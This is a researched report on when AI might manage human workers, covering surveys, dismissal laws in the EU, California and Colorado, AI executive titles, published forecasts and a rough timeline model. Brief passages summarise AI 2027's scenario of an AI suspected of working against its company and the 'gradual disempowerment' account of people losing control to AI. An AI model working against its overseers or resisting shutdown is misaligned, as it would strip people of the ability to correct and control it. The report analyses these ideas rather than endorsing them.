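*A third of workers believe having an AI boss would make them more productive* (Cawley, 2026), a TechRadar article from September 2026, provides a more direct figure. The headline omits the survey's sponsor and the question asked, both of which can easily change such a result. The figure also measures beliefs about productivity, not willingness to work for an AI boss, and an employee could dread having one because they believe it would get more work out of them.

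### What a fifteen-minute job can and can't show

Experiments with short paid tasks are good at isolating one cause because researchers can assign people to managers at random, which employers rarely do. Participants can also criticise the manager without risking their jobs. If the word "algorithm" made people furious or much less willing to work, the Mechanical Turk experiment would probably have shown it.

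Like the tests with simulated workers, these tasks can't show how resentment or trust builds up. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year does the equivalent of 7,200 fifteen-minute tasks, all for the same employer. One misjudgment that costs a worker $1.30 is annoying, but if it happened every month, the worker could miss a promotion.

The experiments are also too small to measure some effects that employers would care about. Suppose AI management raised the share of staff who resign each year from 20% to 22%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 6,500 employees under each kind of manager. The experiments described here had at most a few hundred people per condition.

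The best long-run evidence comes from people already managed by software, and it is mixed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarise research that links algorithmic management to more surveillance, more intense work, greater job insecurity, and less autonomy and job satisfaction. But Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan cite workplaces where people felt empowered by such systems or trusted them to be fair, particularly when the software took account of workers' experience or a human superior oversaw it. Few of these studies compared these workers with similar workers under human managers, so it's hard to tell how much of the unhappiness comes from the software and how much from low pay and insecure contracts.

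### Whether resistance fades

A general dislike of having an AI boss will probably fade with exposure. People often expect to mind more than they do, and Wheeler and colleagues found that those who had already used AI for a task were keener to automate it. Using AI may have made them keener, or enthusiasts may have tried it first. But wider use has not made the public enthusiastic about AI as a whole. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

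Objections to particular practices are more likely to last. Familiarity won't help someone who has no way to appeal, and it may make unfair pay easier to spot. An employer can fix both problems. Wikipedia's developers, for example, added ways to challenge ClueBot. But such fixes cost money, and the employer has to give up some of the control it may have wanted from the software.

Workers seldom choose their managers, so their disapproval slows a company's adoption of AI managers only if they resign, refuse to apply, organise, or persuade legislators to act. Skilled employees with other job offers can do these things most easily, and they have the most status to lose. Resistance is therefore likely to delay AI management most in skilled professions and much less in warehouse and delivery work, where software already gives many of the instructions.

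## Who may direct and dismiss workers under the law

By late 2026, the European Union, California and Colorado had passed laws restricting the use of AI to manage workers. These laws mostly let software assign tasks, set schedules and monitor performance, though employers may have to tell workers about it. The laws require a person to be involved in dismissals, but they differ on when that person must step in and how much the person must do.

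Elsewhere in the United States, employers face few such limits. Most US jobs are "at will", which means the employer can end them for any reason that isn't illegal, and a human doesn't have to choose the reason. Discrimination law still applies. Diez's *From Hire to Fire* describes a tutoring company that paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its hiring software automatically rejected older applicants.

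Most of the new rules had not taken effect by December 2026:

| Law | Whom it protects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) | People whose personal data feeds a decision | In force since May 2018 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through apps such as ride-hailing services | National laws were due by December 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules for employment systems | Job applicants and workers | Apply from December 2, 2027 |
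| California privacy rules on automated decisions | People whose data larger businesses use | Apply from January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Employees | Applies from July 1, 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Job applicants and employees | Applies from January 1, 2027, but a lawsuit may delay enforcement |

### Three European laws

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, as dismissal clearly does. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision. Regulators doubt that employees can consent freely, because they might lose their jobs if they refuse.

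Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it would be easy to avoid if any human click counted as involvement. European regulators' guidance therefore says that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their involvement was more than symbolic.

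The Platform Work Directive is stricter and requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. Those other decisions would presumably include cutting someone's work to almost nothing without closing the account. Platforms must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. The staff who oversee the software must have the power to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

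A directive requires governments to pass laws, so drivers generally can't enforce it against a platform until their country has passed them. In *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, Szabová (2026) described progress across the EU as slow in August and expected the main Czech provisions to apply from January 2027. On the day of the deadline for adopting the rules, the European Commission was still urging governments to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reports that Germany had no plans in May to extend its version to ordinary jobs.

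The AI Act covers ordinary jobs. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to decide on promotion or dismissal, assign tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate workers. Employers may use such systems, but they must tell workers beforehand and have competent people with real powers oversee the systems. Developers must design the systems so that these overseers can disregard the output or stop the system, and must help them stay alert to automation bias. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them by sixteen months, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains.

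The three laws together still leave gaps. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out that none of them covers every management tool in conventional employment, and that an employer can comply with data protection law while setting unreasonable targets. They want the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to guarantee independent human review and to keep employers responsible for software they buy. The Commission's executive vice-president hoped to adopt the proposal in early December, but the European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it.

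### California's second attempt

California's legislature first passed a "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 7, in 2025. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, and regulated the use of AI in hiring, pay and promotion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025. He shared its author's concerns but objected to its "unfocused notification requirements", which would have applied even to harmless tools (Cardman, 2025, *California Passes a Bunch of New Employment Laws*).

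Newsom signed a narrower successor, SB 947, on September 30, 2026. Unions had said that his decisions on a set of nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and he signed seven of them, as Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports. The signed text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bans sole reliance on an automated system for discipline and dismissal. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, four duties follow:

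1. A person must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, work samples or interviews.
2. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
3. The employee must receive a written notice, along with the decision, explaining that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result.
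4. The employer must describe the employee's own data that the system used, if the employee asks.

The law doesn't define "primarily", and an employer could avoid giving the notice by claiming that the software was only one consideration. But once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the output.

Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. An earlier version, described in an analysis by the California Legislature, required the human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". It also prohibited employers from using customer ratings as the only or main data for employment decisions. The final law requires only corroboration, which may include online customer reviews. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) also show that legislators removed workers' right to sue and changed "worker"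 to "employee". California treats app-based drivers as contractors, so the law probably doesn't cover them, even though software has managed them longer than other workers.

### Colorado's rule about review

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, defines "meaningful human review" more carefully than California does. The reviewer must have training, the authority to override the decision, and knowledge of the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

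This definition is good, but it applies late in the process. An employer may let software dismiss a worker and then has 30 days to explain the software's role. The worker can then request a review, which the employer must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law doesn't cover routine scheduling and workflow management unless they materially affect something like pay or access to the job.

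It's also unclear when Colorado will enforce the law. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the 2024 version, and a federal court barred enforcement until two weeks after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. According to the law firm Proskauer, the order allows that request to come after any replacement law. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended. Even so, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) treats January 1 as the real start of compliance for both Colorado's law and California's privacy rules in *A view from DC*.

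### The same dismissal under each law

Suppose an AI system recommends dismissing Ana, a warehouse picker, because her picking rate has fallen by 20% in a month. In one case, a manager looks at her recent assignments, asks her what happened, and then decides to dismiss her. In another, the manager has 40 recommendations to clear in half an hour and approves them all. In a third, the system emails the dismissal letter itself.

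| Law | A manager reviews it | A manager only signs it | Nobody looks at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Article doesn't apply | Probably counts as automated | Illegal unless an exception applies |
| Platform Work Directive, if Ana worked through an app | Legal, with written reasons | Doubtful, because a person must take the decision | Illegal |
| California SB 947 | Legal, with a notice if the output was the main basis | Illegal if the output was the main basis and nobody corroborated it | Illegal |
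| California privacy rules | Rules don't apply | Counts as automated, so Ana generally gets a notice and an opt-out or appeal | Same as signing |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Legal, with notice and an explanation if the output influenced the result | Legal, with notice, an explanation and possibly a later review | Same as signing |

The middle column varies most. California's privacy rules have the clearest test for human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan summarises them, a decision has human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The manager with 40 recommendations fails this test because he or she has the authority but does none of the analysis.

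### Why a signature may not be enough

A signature requirement keeps formal authority with a person, but real authority stays with the system unless that person knows enough to disagree. A manager with half an hour to review 40 recommendations has 45 seconds for each, while spending an hour on each would take a full working week. The employer effectively decides how much time each review gets when it sets the manager's workload, and the signature doesn't show how long the review took.

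Perhaps Ana's rate fell because the warehouse had moved her to heavier goods. A manager who talked to her would find out, but one who only compared the recommendation with the scanner data would see the same fall in productivity that the system detected. California's law seems to allow corroboration by scanner data alone, since the person may use the same data that produced the output.

In December 2023, the EU's highest court came close to a test of real authority when it ruled on a German company that calculated credit scores for lenders. The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, an AI recommendation to dismiss someone could be the legally important decision if managers nearly always follow it.

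But a high rate of agreement is hard to interpret. If a careful reviewer would reject 5% of a system's recommendations, the chance of that reviewer approving 40 in a row is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so a run of 40 approvals at a small firm is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. For 200 in a row, the chance is less than 1 in 10,000, so regulators could detect rubber-stamping at a large employer if they knew roughly how often the system was wrong. An employer could test its reviewers more directly by adding a few recommendations it knows are bad.

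### AI chief executives and a minister

A few organisations have given AI an executive title without much power. In 2022 the Chinese video game company NetDragon made a virtual character called Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. Dictador, a Polish drinks company, gave the same title to a humanoid robot called Mika, whose tasks included choosing artists to design bottles. Human executives continued to make the major decisions. An essay by two management scholars, republished by Stuff, describes both appointments as "probably publicity stunts".

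Company law helps explain why such titles have so little effect. In Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, every director must be a natural person. A board can call a program its chief executive, but the people on the board still appoint the company's officers and answer to shareholders.

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that an AI assistant called Diella would be the minister for public procurement, but the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Diella could still gain real authority, with or without the title of minister, if officials followed its assessments when awarding contracts.

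The essay in Stuff also describes the reverse arrangement. Sam Altman has said he could imagine remaining the public face of OpenAI while AI ran most of the company. The essay compares this to the Mechanical Turk in reverse, referring to the eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Altman's arrangement would be a much bigger change than Tang Yu's appointment, but it would not appear in the list of company officers.

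### Microsoft's draft code and the power to stop

Some companies are writing their own rules to keep people in command. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and should fail at a job rather than break the rules to finish it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

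In October, The Next Web reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had compared an advanced model to a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker. Companies already limit what such employees can do alone, and Nadella argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

The power to stop an AI system is a sensible defence against one that goes wrong, but it protects workers less than the dismissal laws do. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this power is a veto (level 6), whereas a rule that a person must take the decision keeps the system at level 5 or below. An agent can send a dismissal letter in a second, before anyone thinks of stopping it, and the person authorised to stop it works for the employer.

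### The case for limits, and the cost

The best argument for requiring a person is that software misses facts that anyone on the spot would notice. Johnson quotes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente. Because she has a hoarse voice, she has struggled with software that scores her empathy. A supervisor who knew her would allow for that. A person can also hear an appeal. According to Diez, one Amazon Flex driver who complained about his automated dismissal received only generic automated replies.

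Business groups mainly object to the cost. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). For dismissals alone, the time needed for review seems modest. If a proper review takes two hours, a firm that dismisses twenty people a year spends 40 hours on it. Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, which dismissed about 300 workers over productivity in thirteen months, would have needed about 600 hours, or roughly a third of one manager's working year. Platforms that deactivate thousands of workers would need much more time, but they also make the most unchecked mistakes.

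Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms where consulting workers about new technology improved job quality and kept the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to settle whether worker protections slow down useful systems, but the result is a reason to doubt that they necessarily do.

Businesses have a better objection to Colorado's draft regulations, which presume that an AI output influenced a decision if a reviewer looked at the output and the decision matches it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently would also trigger the presumption, so employers would have less reason to pay for a careful review. This is a real problem, but employers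 can rebut the presumption with evidence that the reviewer independently examined substantial information, so a careful employer would mostly have to keep better records.

Some critics might instead complain that these laws protect workers in name only, and the penalties partly support that complaint. California's civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a review costs an employer $100 in a manager's time, skipping it is cheaper whenever the chance of a penalty is below 20%. But the state can also seek other remedies. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) lists reinstatement among them, which could cost an employer far more than the review. Employees can't sue under SB 947 themselves, so deterrence depends on how many cases California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors take up.

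## Dated forecasts of AI managers and the arguments behind them

Laws can delay AI managers, but they don't determine when AI will be good enough or when employers will want it. Several people and companies have published forecasts since 2024. As with Gartner's 2015 prediction of "robo-bosses", it's hard to tell what would make most of them true.

Gartner made another forecast in October 2024, predicting that through 2026, 20% of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure, eliminating more than half of their middle-management posts (Gartner, 2024). GIXtools' *AI dominates Gartner's 2025 predictions* quotes Gartner's reasoning that AI would take over scheduling, reporting and performance monitoring for the remaining staff, so each remaining manager could look after more people. Scheduling and monitoring are part of a manager's job, so this forecast comes closer than most to AI managing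 people.

The deadline is now weeks away. If the organisations were of average size, the total number of middle managers should have fallen by more than 10% (half of 20%). In the *Wall Street Journal* analysis of US public companies, the number fell by about 6% from all causes since the end of 2021. So the forecast looks wrong, although cuts at many small organisations could have fulfilled it without changing the total much. The forecast also included no way to tell whether AI caused a cut.

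### AI 2027 and its three years from employee to manager

The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. Its stages include:

- **Mid-2025.** AI systems work "more like employees", taking instructions over Slack and making large changes to code.
- **Early 2026.** The best model is like a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management.
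- **January 2027.** Every researcher at OpenBrain manages a team of AIs.
- **June 2027.** The AIs form a company within the company, with its own divisions and managers. Most of the human staff have nothing useful to add, and some do harm by micromanaging.
- **September 2027.** The people at OpenBrain have about as much to do with its daily work as a board of directors.
- **2028.** AI directs people who are building factories, giving them detailed instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses.
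- **2029.** People are obsolete, and some managers only pretend to do their jobs.

The last two stages come from the more pessimistic of two endings, in which nobody slows down and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In this version, AI goes from employee to hands-on manager of people in about three years, and roughly a year later it hardly needs human workers. It also gets real authority before most workers have an AI boss. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

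A story as detailed as AI 2027 is very unlikely to come true in full. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged the trade-off between being specific and being right, and said the overall timeline had been close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. The story is more useful as a sequence of events whose speed people can compare with reality.

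### How the authors moved their dates

A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 says that 2027 was the authors' most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the story.

They have since moved their dates both earlier and later. Their later forecasts are for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

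*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The method assumes that the speedup minus 1 grows exponentially. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At Kokotajlo's estimate of five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Estimates of the present speedup vary a lot, though. Kokotajlo's lower bound was 1.04 times, while an Anthropic staff survey in April averaged 4 times.

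In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their original story. They found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the story's pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. In the story, AI becomes a hands-on manager of people in mid-2028, about 39 months after April 2025. At 75% of the story's pace, this would take 52 months, until around August 2029. At 65%, it would take until about April 2030.

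On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts sharply earlier. METR's report on Anthropic attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration there to AI, and the forecasters used it to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. That was five months ahead of the story. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define as an AI that a company would choose over the world's best team of human researchers if it couldn't have both. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

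White-collar work includes most management, so this is the closest we have to a dated forecast that AI will be able to manage people. It deserves attention because the authors have published their methods and publicly corrected themselves. But less than three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. They revised the forecast mainly because of that one METR report, whose estimate was very uncertain. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though its authors are calling for one.

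### Altman's AI-run division and AI chief executive

In October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman how soon AI would run 85% of one division of OpenAI, excluding any tiny, insignificant division. Altman answered, "Some small single-digit number of years, not very far." If that means two to four years, he was predicting it would happen between late 2027 and late 2029.

The full exchange, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, leaves it unclear what "run" means. It could describe a finance division where AI processes 85% of the invoices, or one where AI decides what 85% of the staff do. Cowen also predicted that within two and a half years, two or three people with AI would run billion-dollar companies, and Altman thought AI could do this even sooner. But companies that small would have hardly anyone for an AI to supervise.

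Altman also wanted OpenAI to be the first big company with an AI chief executive, and told Cowen it would be shameful if it wasn't. He gave no date for that, but in February 2026 he said that superintelligence would at some point do a chief executive's job better than any human, and that early versions might be "only a couple of years away" (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*). The same article quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who had just predicted that white-collar work would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027.

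By July 2026 Altman had said on a podcast that the world wants to know which person is responsible for a company's decisions, and that people "don't really want an AI CEO", according to The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO*. The article treats this as a reversal and points out that a message about irreplaceable humans suits a company whose products get blamed for job cuts.

It was only partly a reversal. In October Altman had told Cowen that people trust other people more than AI, even when they shouldn't, and that society might take much longer to get comfortable with AI making decisions than AI would take to get good at them. The July remark about responsibility fits that view. His new concession was that AI systems "seem to really deeply struggle with" a kind of judgment that people are very good at. If he still believes that, his forecast for the division should be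 later too, unless its work requires little of that judgment.

### Undated forecasts and a question nobody asks

Lukas Petersson, whose company set up Luna's shop, makes the bolder prediction that AI will run companies completely and employ people, according to The Next Web's coverage of Luna's first dismissal. He gives no date, so his forecast can't be tested against any particular year. But he is clearly talking about AI having authority over people, which most of the other forecasters are not.

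No major expert survey or public forecasting question appears to ask directly when AI will supervise people. The closest surveys ask about ability or automation. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. Both dates now look late. The 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions is a good reason not to treat a forecast of when AI could do managers' tasks as a forecast of when it could replace managers.

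One of Gartner's newer predictions, reported in *These are Gartner's top strategic predictions* (Gibson, 2026), is that by 2030 physical AI, such as robots and drones, will assist 80% of front-line workers at international companies. This doesn't forecast when AI will manage people, since a worker with a robot assistant may still take orders from a person.

The table gives each main forecast a plausible test. Where a forecaster set none, the test is only a suggestion.

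| Made | Forecast | Due | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Gartner: AI flattens 20% of organisations | End of 2026 | They have cut over half their middle-management posts because of AI |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: AI is a hands-on manager | 2028 | Large numbers of factory builders take detailed instructions from AI |
| October 2025 | Altman: AI mostly runs a sizeable OpenAI division | About 2027–2029 | AI sets most of the division's priorities and assigns its work |
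| February 2026 | Altman: early superintelligence | About 2028 | None set, and early versions need not outperform a chief executive |
| August 2026 | Petersson: AIs employ people | No date | A company hires and directs staff with no person approving its decisions |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues: 35–65% chance of AI that can automate white-collar work | End of 2027 | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

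An AI that passes the last test in this table might not direct anyone, so counting successes would reveal little about AI managers. The reasons people give for expecting a short or long wait are more informative than the dates.

### Why the change could come quickly

Competition rewards fast decisions. If a project needs 50 approvals and each waits four hours for a busy manager, the approvals add 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks. An AI system that takes a minute over each would add 50 minutes. A firm that keeps human approvals may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if its managers make slightly better decisions. *AI 2027* applies the same reasoning to countries. In its scenario, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI that the company's researchers suspect of working against them, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

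But speed doesn't help if the decisions are bad, such as Luna ordering a thousand toilet seat covers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that careless companies often fall behind their competitors, as self-driving car companies with poor safety records did. The argument from competition is therefore most convincing for decisions a firm can cheaply undo, such as how a shop schedules its shifts. It is less convincing for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a drug company dropping a promising drug and losing its research team.

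Checking can also become the bottleneck. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to check what one copy of a model does in a day. If "several" means three, checking everything takes three full-time reviewers per copy, and one reviewer with ten copies can check only a thirtieth of their work. In August, OpenAI already counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human one, so someone who did nothing but review would have about two and a half hours for each agent workday. At some point a company has to slow the agents down, use other AI to check them, or accept most of their output unread.

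The best reply is that people don't need to check everything. An auditor checks a sample of a company's transactions, and a random sample of an AI's decisions can show its usual error rate quite accurately. But sampling works badly for rare disasters. If one decision in 10,000 is disastrous and a reviewer samples 3% of them, the reviewer has only a 3% chance of seeing any given disaster. So a firm could safely rely on sampling for rotas long before it could for decisions that might bankrupt it.

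AI may also become good at planning before robots are good at physical work. In that case, firms would want AI to decide what to do and people to do it. This is how Claudius restocked its refrigerator, and it's why the AI in *AI 2027* directs human builders. It reverses the division of labour Simon described in 1960, when he expected people to keep the parts of management that involve dealing with other people.

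This advantage might not last. By the end of 2028 in the story, the factories produce a million robots a month, and those robots don't need a manager who can handle people. Planning physical work also requires knowing what is in the room. Luna kept asking Felix to pick up an electrical cover because it had only a photo. Cheap cameras and better vision models should fix that mistake, but a builder will still notice damp plaster or a colleague's bad back before the AI does.

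The most unusual argument for a short interval is that people can lose control to AI without anyone choosing to hand it over. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose that leverage. This can happen even if no AI seeks power, because each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it. The losses also reinforce one another. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who want to restrict those companies.

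Similarly, an office team that follows an AI's plans for two years may lose the people who knew how to make different ones. Its manager could still reject the AI's plan but would have no alternative. Nobody would announce this change, so a forecast that dates AI management from an announcement will put the date too late.

Kulveit and colleagues argue for the process they describe but do not measure it, and people can resist it. A firm can track how often staff override its AI, have a team plan without AI once a quarter, or keep a second supplier. These precautions cost money, and a competitor can save by skipping them, so a firm is better able to resist if it has comfortable profits or a regulator that insists on them.

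### Why it could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could be as important as electricity, but they expect it to spread at a similar pace. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and adopting those products. They argue that adoption happens only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors. Replacing the steam engine with one big motor achieved little. The gains came when owners rebuilt the factories with a small motor at each machine and retrained workers and managers to use the new layout.

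Altman told Cowen that OpenAI was "very far" from replacing email and Slack with agents that settle most matters among themselves and refer the rest to people. He suspected the models were nearly good enough, and blamed the delay on nobody having tried, because people "get stuck in their own ways of doing things". If habit delays a change like this at OpenAI, it will probably delay AI managers for much longer at a hospital or a town council.

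New companies, such as Uber in its early years, don't have those habits. A start-up that takes customers from older firms can make AI managers common in an industry even if those firms don't change. This is a good reply for shops and delivery, where a new firm can start with a lease or an app, but a poor one for hospitals, railways and schools, which new competitors rarely replace.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make the opposite forecast to Petersson's, that AI's progress will turn people into managers of AI. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, which includes specifying tasks and monitoring the results.

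Accountability also slows the move to AI managers. Altman's point about the chief executive applies to any manager whose mistakes can end in court, because somebody has to answer for the decision and few people want to answer for one they didn't make. Insurers could eventually solve part of this by pricing the risk. Gibson lists a Gartner prediction that by 2030 insurers rather than regulators will drive AI governance, because companies will have to meet strict standards to get cheaper liability cover. Until insurers have seen enough claims to set a price, they are likely to charge a lot or require human approval.

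But one person can be accountable for a great many decisions. A chain could name one executive who answers for the staff of 500 shops and let AI manage those staff. Requiring an accountable person therefore does much more to keep the title of manager with humans than to keep them doing the work.

Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, meaning what people know but haven't written down. Altman told Cowen that OpenAI brought in human experts to understand a partner country's culture, and that he would be surprised if GPT-6 had those "intangibles". *AI 2027*, however, argues that an AI reading all of a company's messages would know more about its internal politics than any employee. That is plausible for an office that does everything on Slack, but much less so for a kitchen, where the cook learns from the chef's face that the soup is too salty.

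Rare but costly errors may be the hardest problem, because it takes a long time to collect evidence that an AI avoids them. If issuing a weekly rota without a supervisor's check saves $20, and a serious mistake, such as leaving a pharmacy without a pharmacist, costs $100,000, the saving covers the risk only if serious mistakes happen in fewer than 1 in 5,000 rotas. To be reasonably sure of that, an employer needs about 15,000 rotas in a row (three times 5,000) without a serious mistake.

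| Who collects the evidence | Rotas per week | Time to reach 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One shop | 1 | 288 years |
| A chain of 500 shops | 500 | 30 weeks |
| A software vendor with 20,000 shops | 20,000 | Under a week |

A large chain could therefore be confident within a year, provided its shops are similar and nobody changes the model. Supporters of AI managers can also point out that an AI only has to do as well as human supervisors, who make mistakes too. If supervisors leave out the pharmacist once in 2,000 rotas, 6,000 AI rotas without that mistake would be enough. But decisions such as buying a competitor are too rare and too varied for anyone to pool the evidence in this way.

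### If AI replaces the people it would manage

Both sides of this argument mostly assume there will still be staff to manage. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, sets out three views of AI and work: it could eliminate jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones, and it could do all three at once. AI managers would have plenty of people to direct if jobs were reshaped or created, but fewer if jobs were eliminated.

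The number of people with an AI boss could rise and then fall. If AI directs 10% of the staff at a firm with 100 employees, 10 people have an AI boss. If AI later directs 60% of the staff but the firm has shrunk to 60 people, 36 do. If AI eventually directs everyone and only 10 people are left, the number is back to 10, and a survey that counted them only at the start and the end would miss the rise and fall.

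This matters most in research. By definition, a company would give up all its human researchers to keep a superhuman AI researcher. If one arrives in 2027, AI could become able to lead a research team only very shortly before the team has no people in it. Laboratories would then have used AI as interns and colleagues, but hardly ever as managers of people.

Employers may also find that they have cut too many people. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2029, companies will rehire 30% of the employees they dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost. Even then, 70% would not be rehired. Angelo notes that there was little sign of mass replacement at the start of 2026, citing a 2025 Thomson Reuters analysis in which AI had raised productivity at professional firms somewhat without causing mass layoffs. The possibility that AI will replace workers is a stronger reason to doubt that it will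 manage programmers than to doubt that it will manage nurses or cleaners, whose work is physical.

### An illustrative estimate

Much of the disagreement comes from people forecasting different things. *AI 2027*'s authors mostly forecast capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly forecast adoption. A rough model can show how much this matters. It splits the wait into four parts, in years from the end of 2026:

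- *C*, **capability**: how long until AI can do the job well in a realistic trial.
- *R*, **reliability**: how much longer it takes to collect evidence that AI rarely makes serious mistakes.
- *P*, **permission**: how long until the law, insurers and whoever answers for the result allow AI to decide without approval.
- *A*, **adoption**: how much longer until one in ten suitable organisations uses it this way.

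Lawmakers and insurers can work on permission while developers improve the AI, so the total is

wait = max(*C* + *R*, *P*) + *A*.

The model covers three jobs. In the shop, AI issues the rota and finds cover for absences. In the research team, it chooses projects and assigns them to people. In the company, it makes the chief executive's decisions, though the board is still human. Every input below is an assumption, chosen to be plausible.

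| Job | Assumed *C* | Assumed *R* | Assumed *P* | Assumed *A* | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop rota | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 years | End of 2029 |
| Research team | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 years | End of 2032 |
| Whole company | 3 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 years | End of 2041 |

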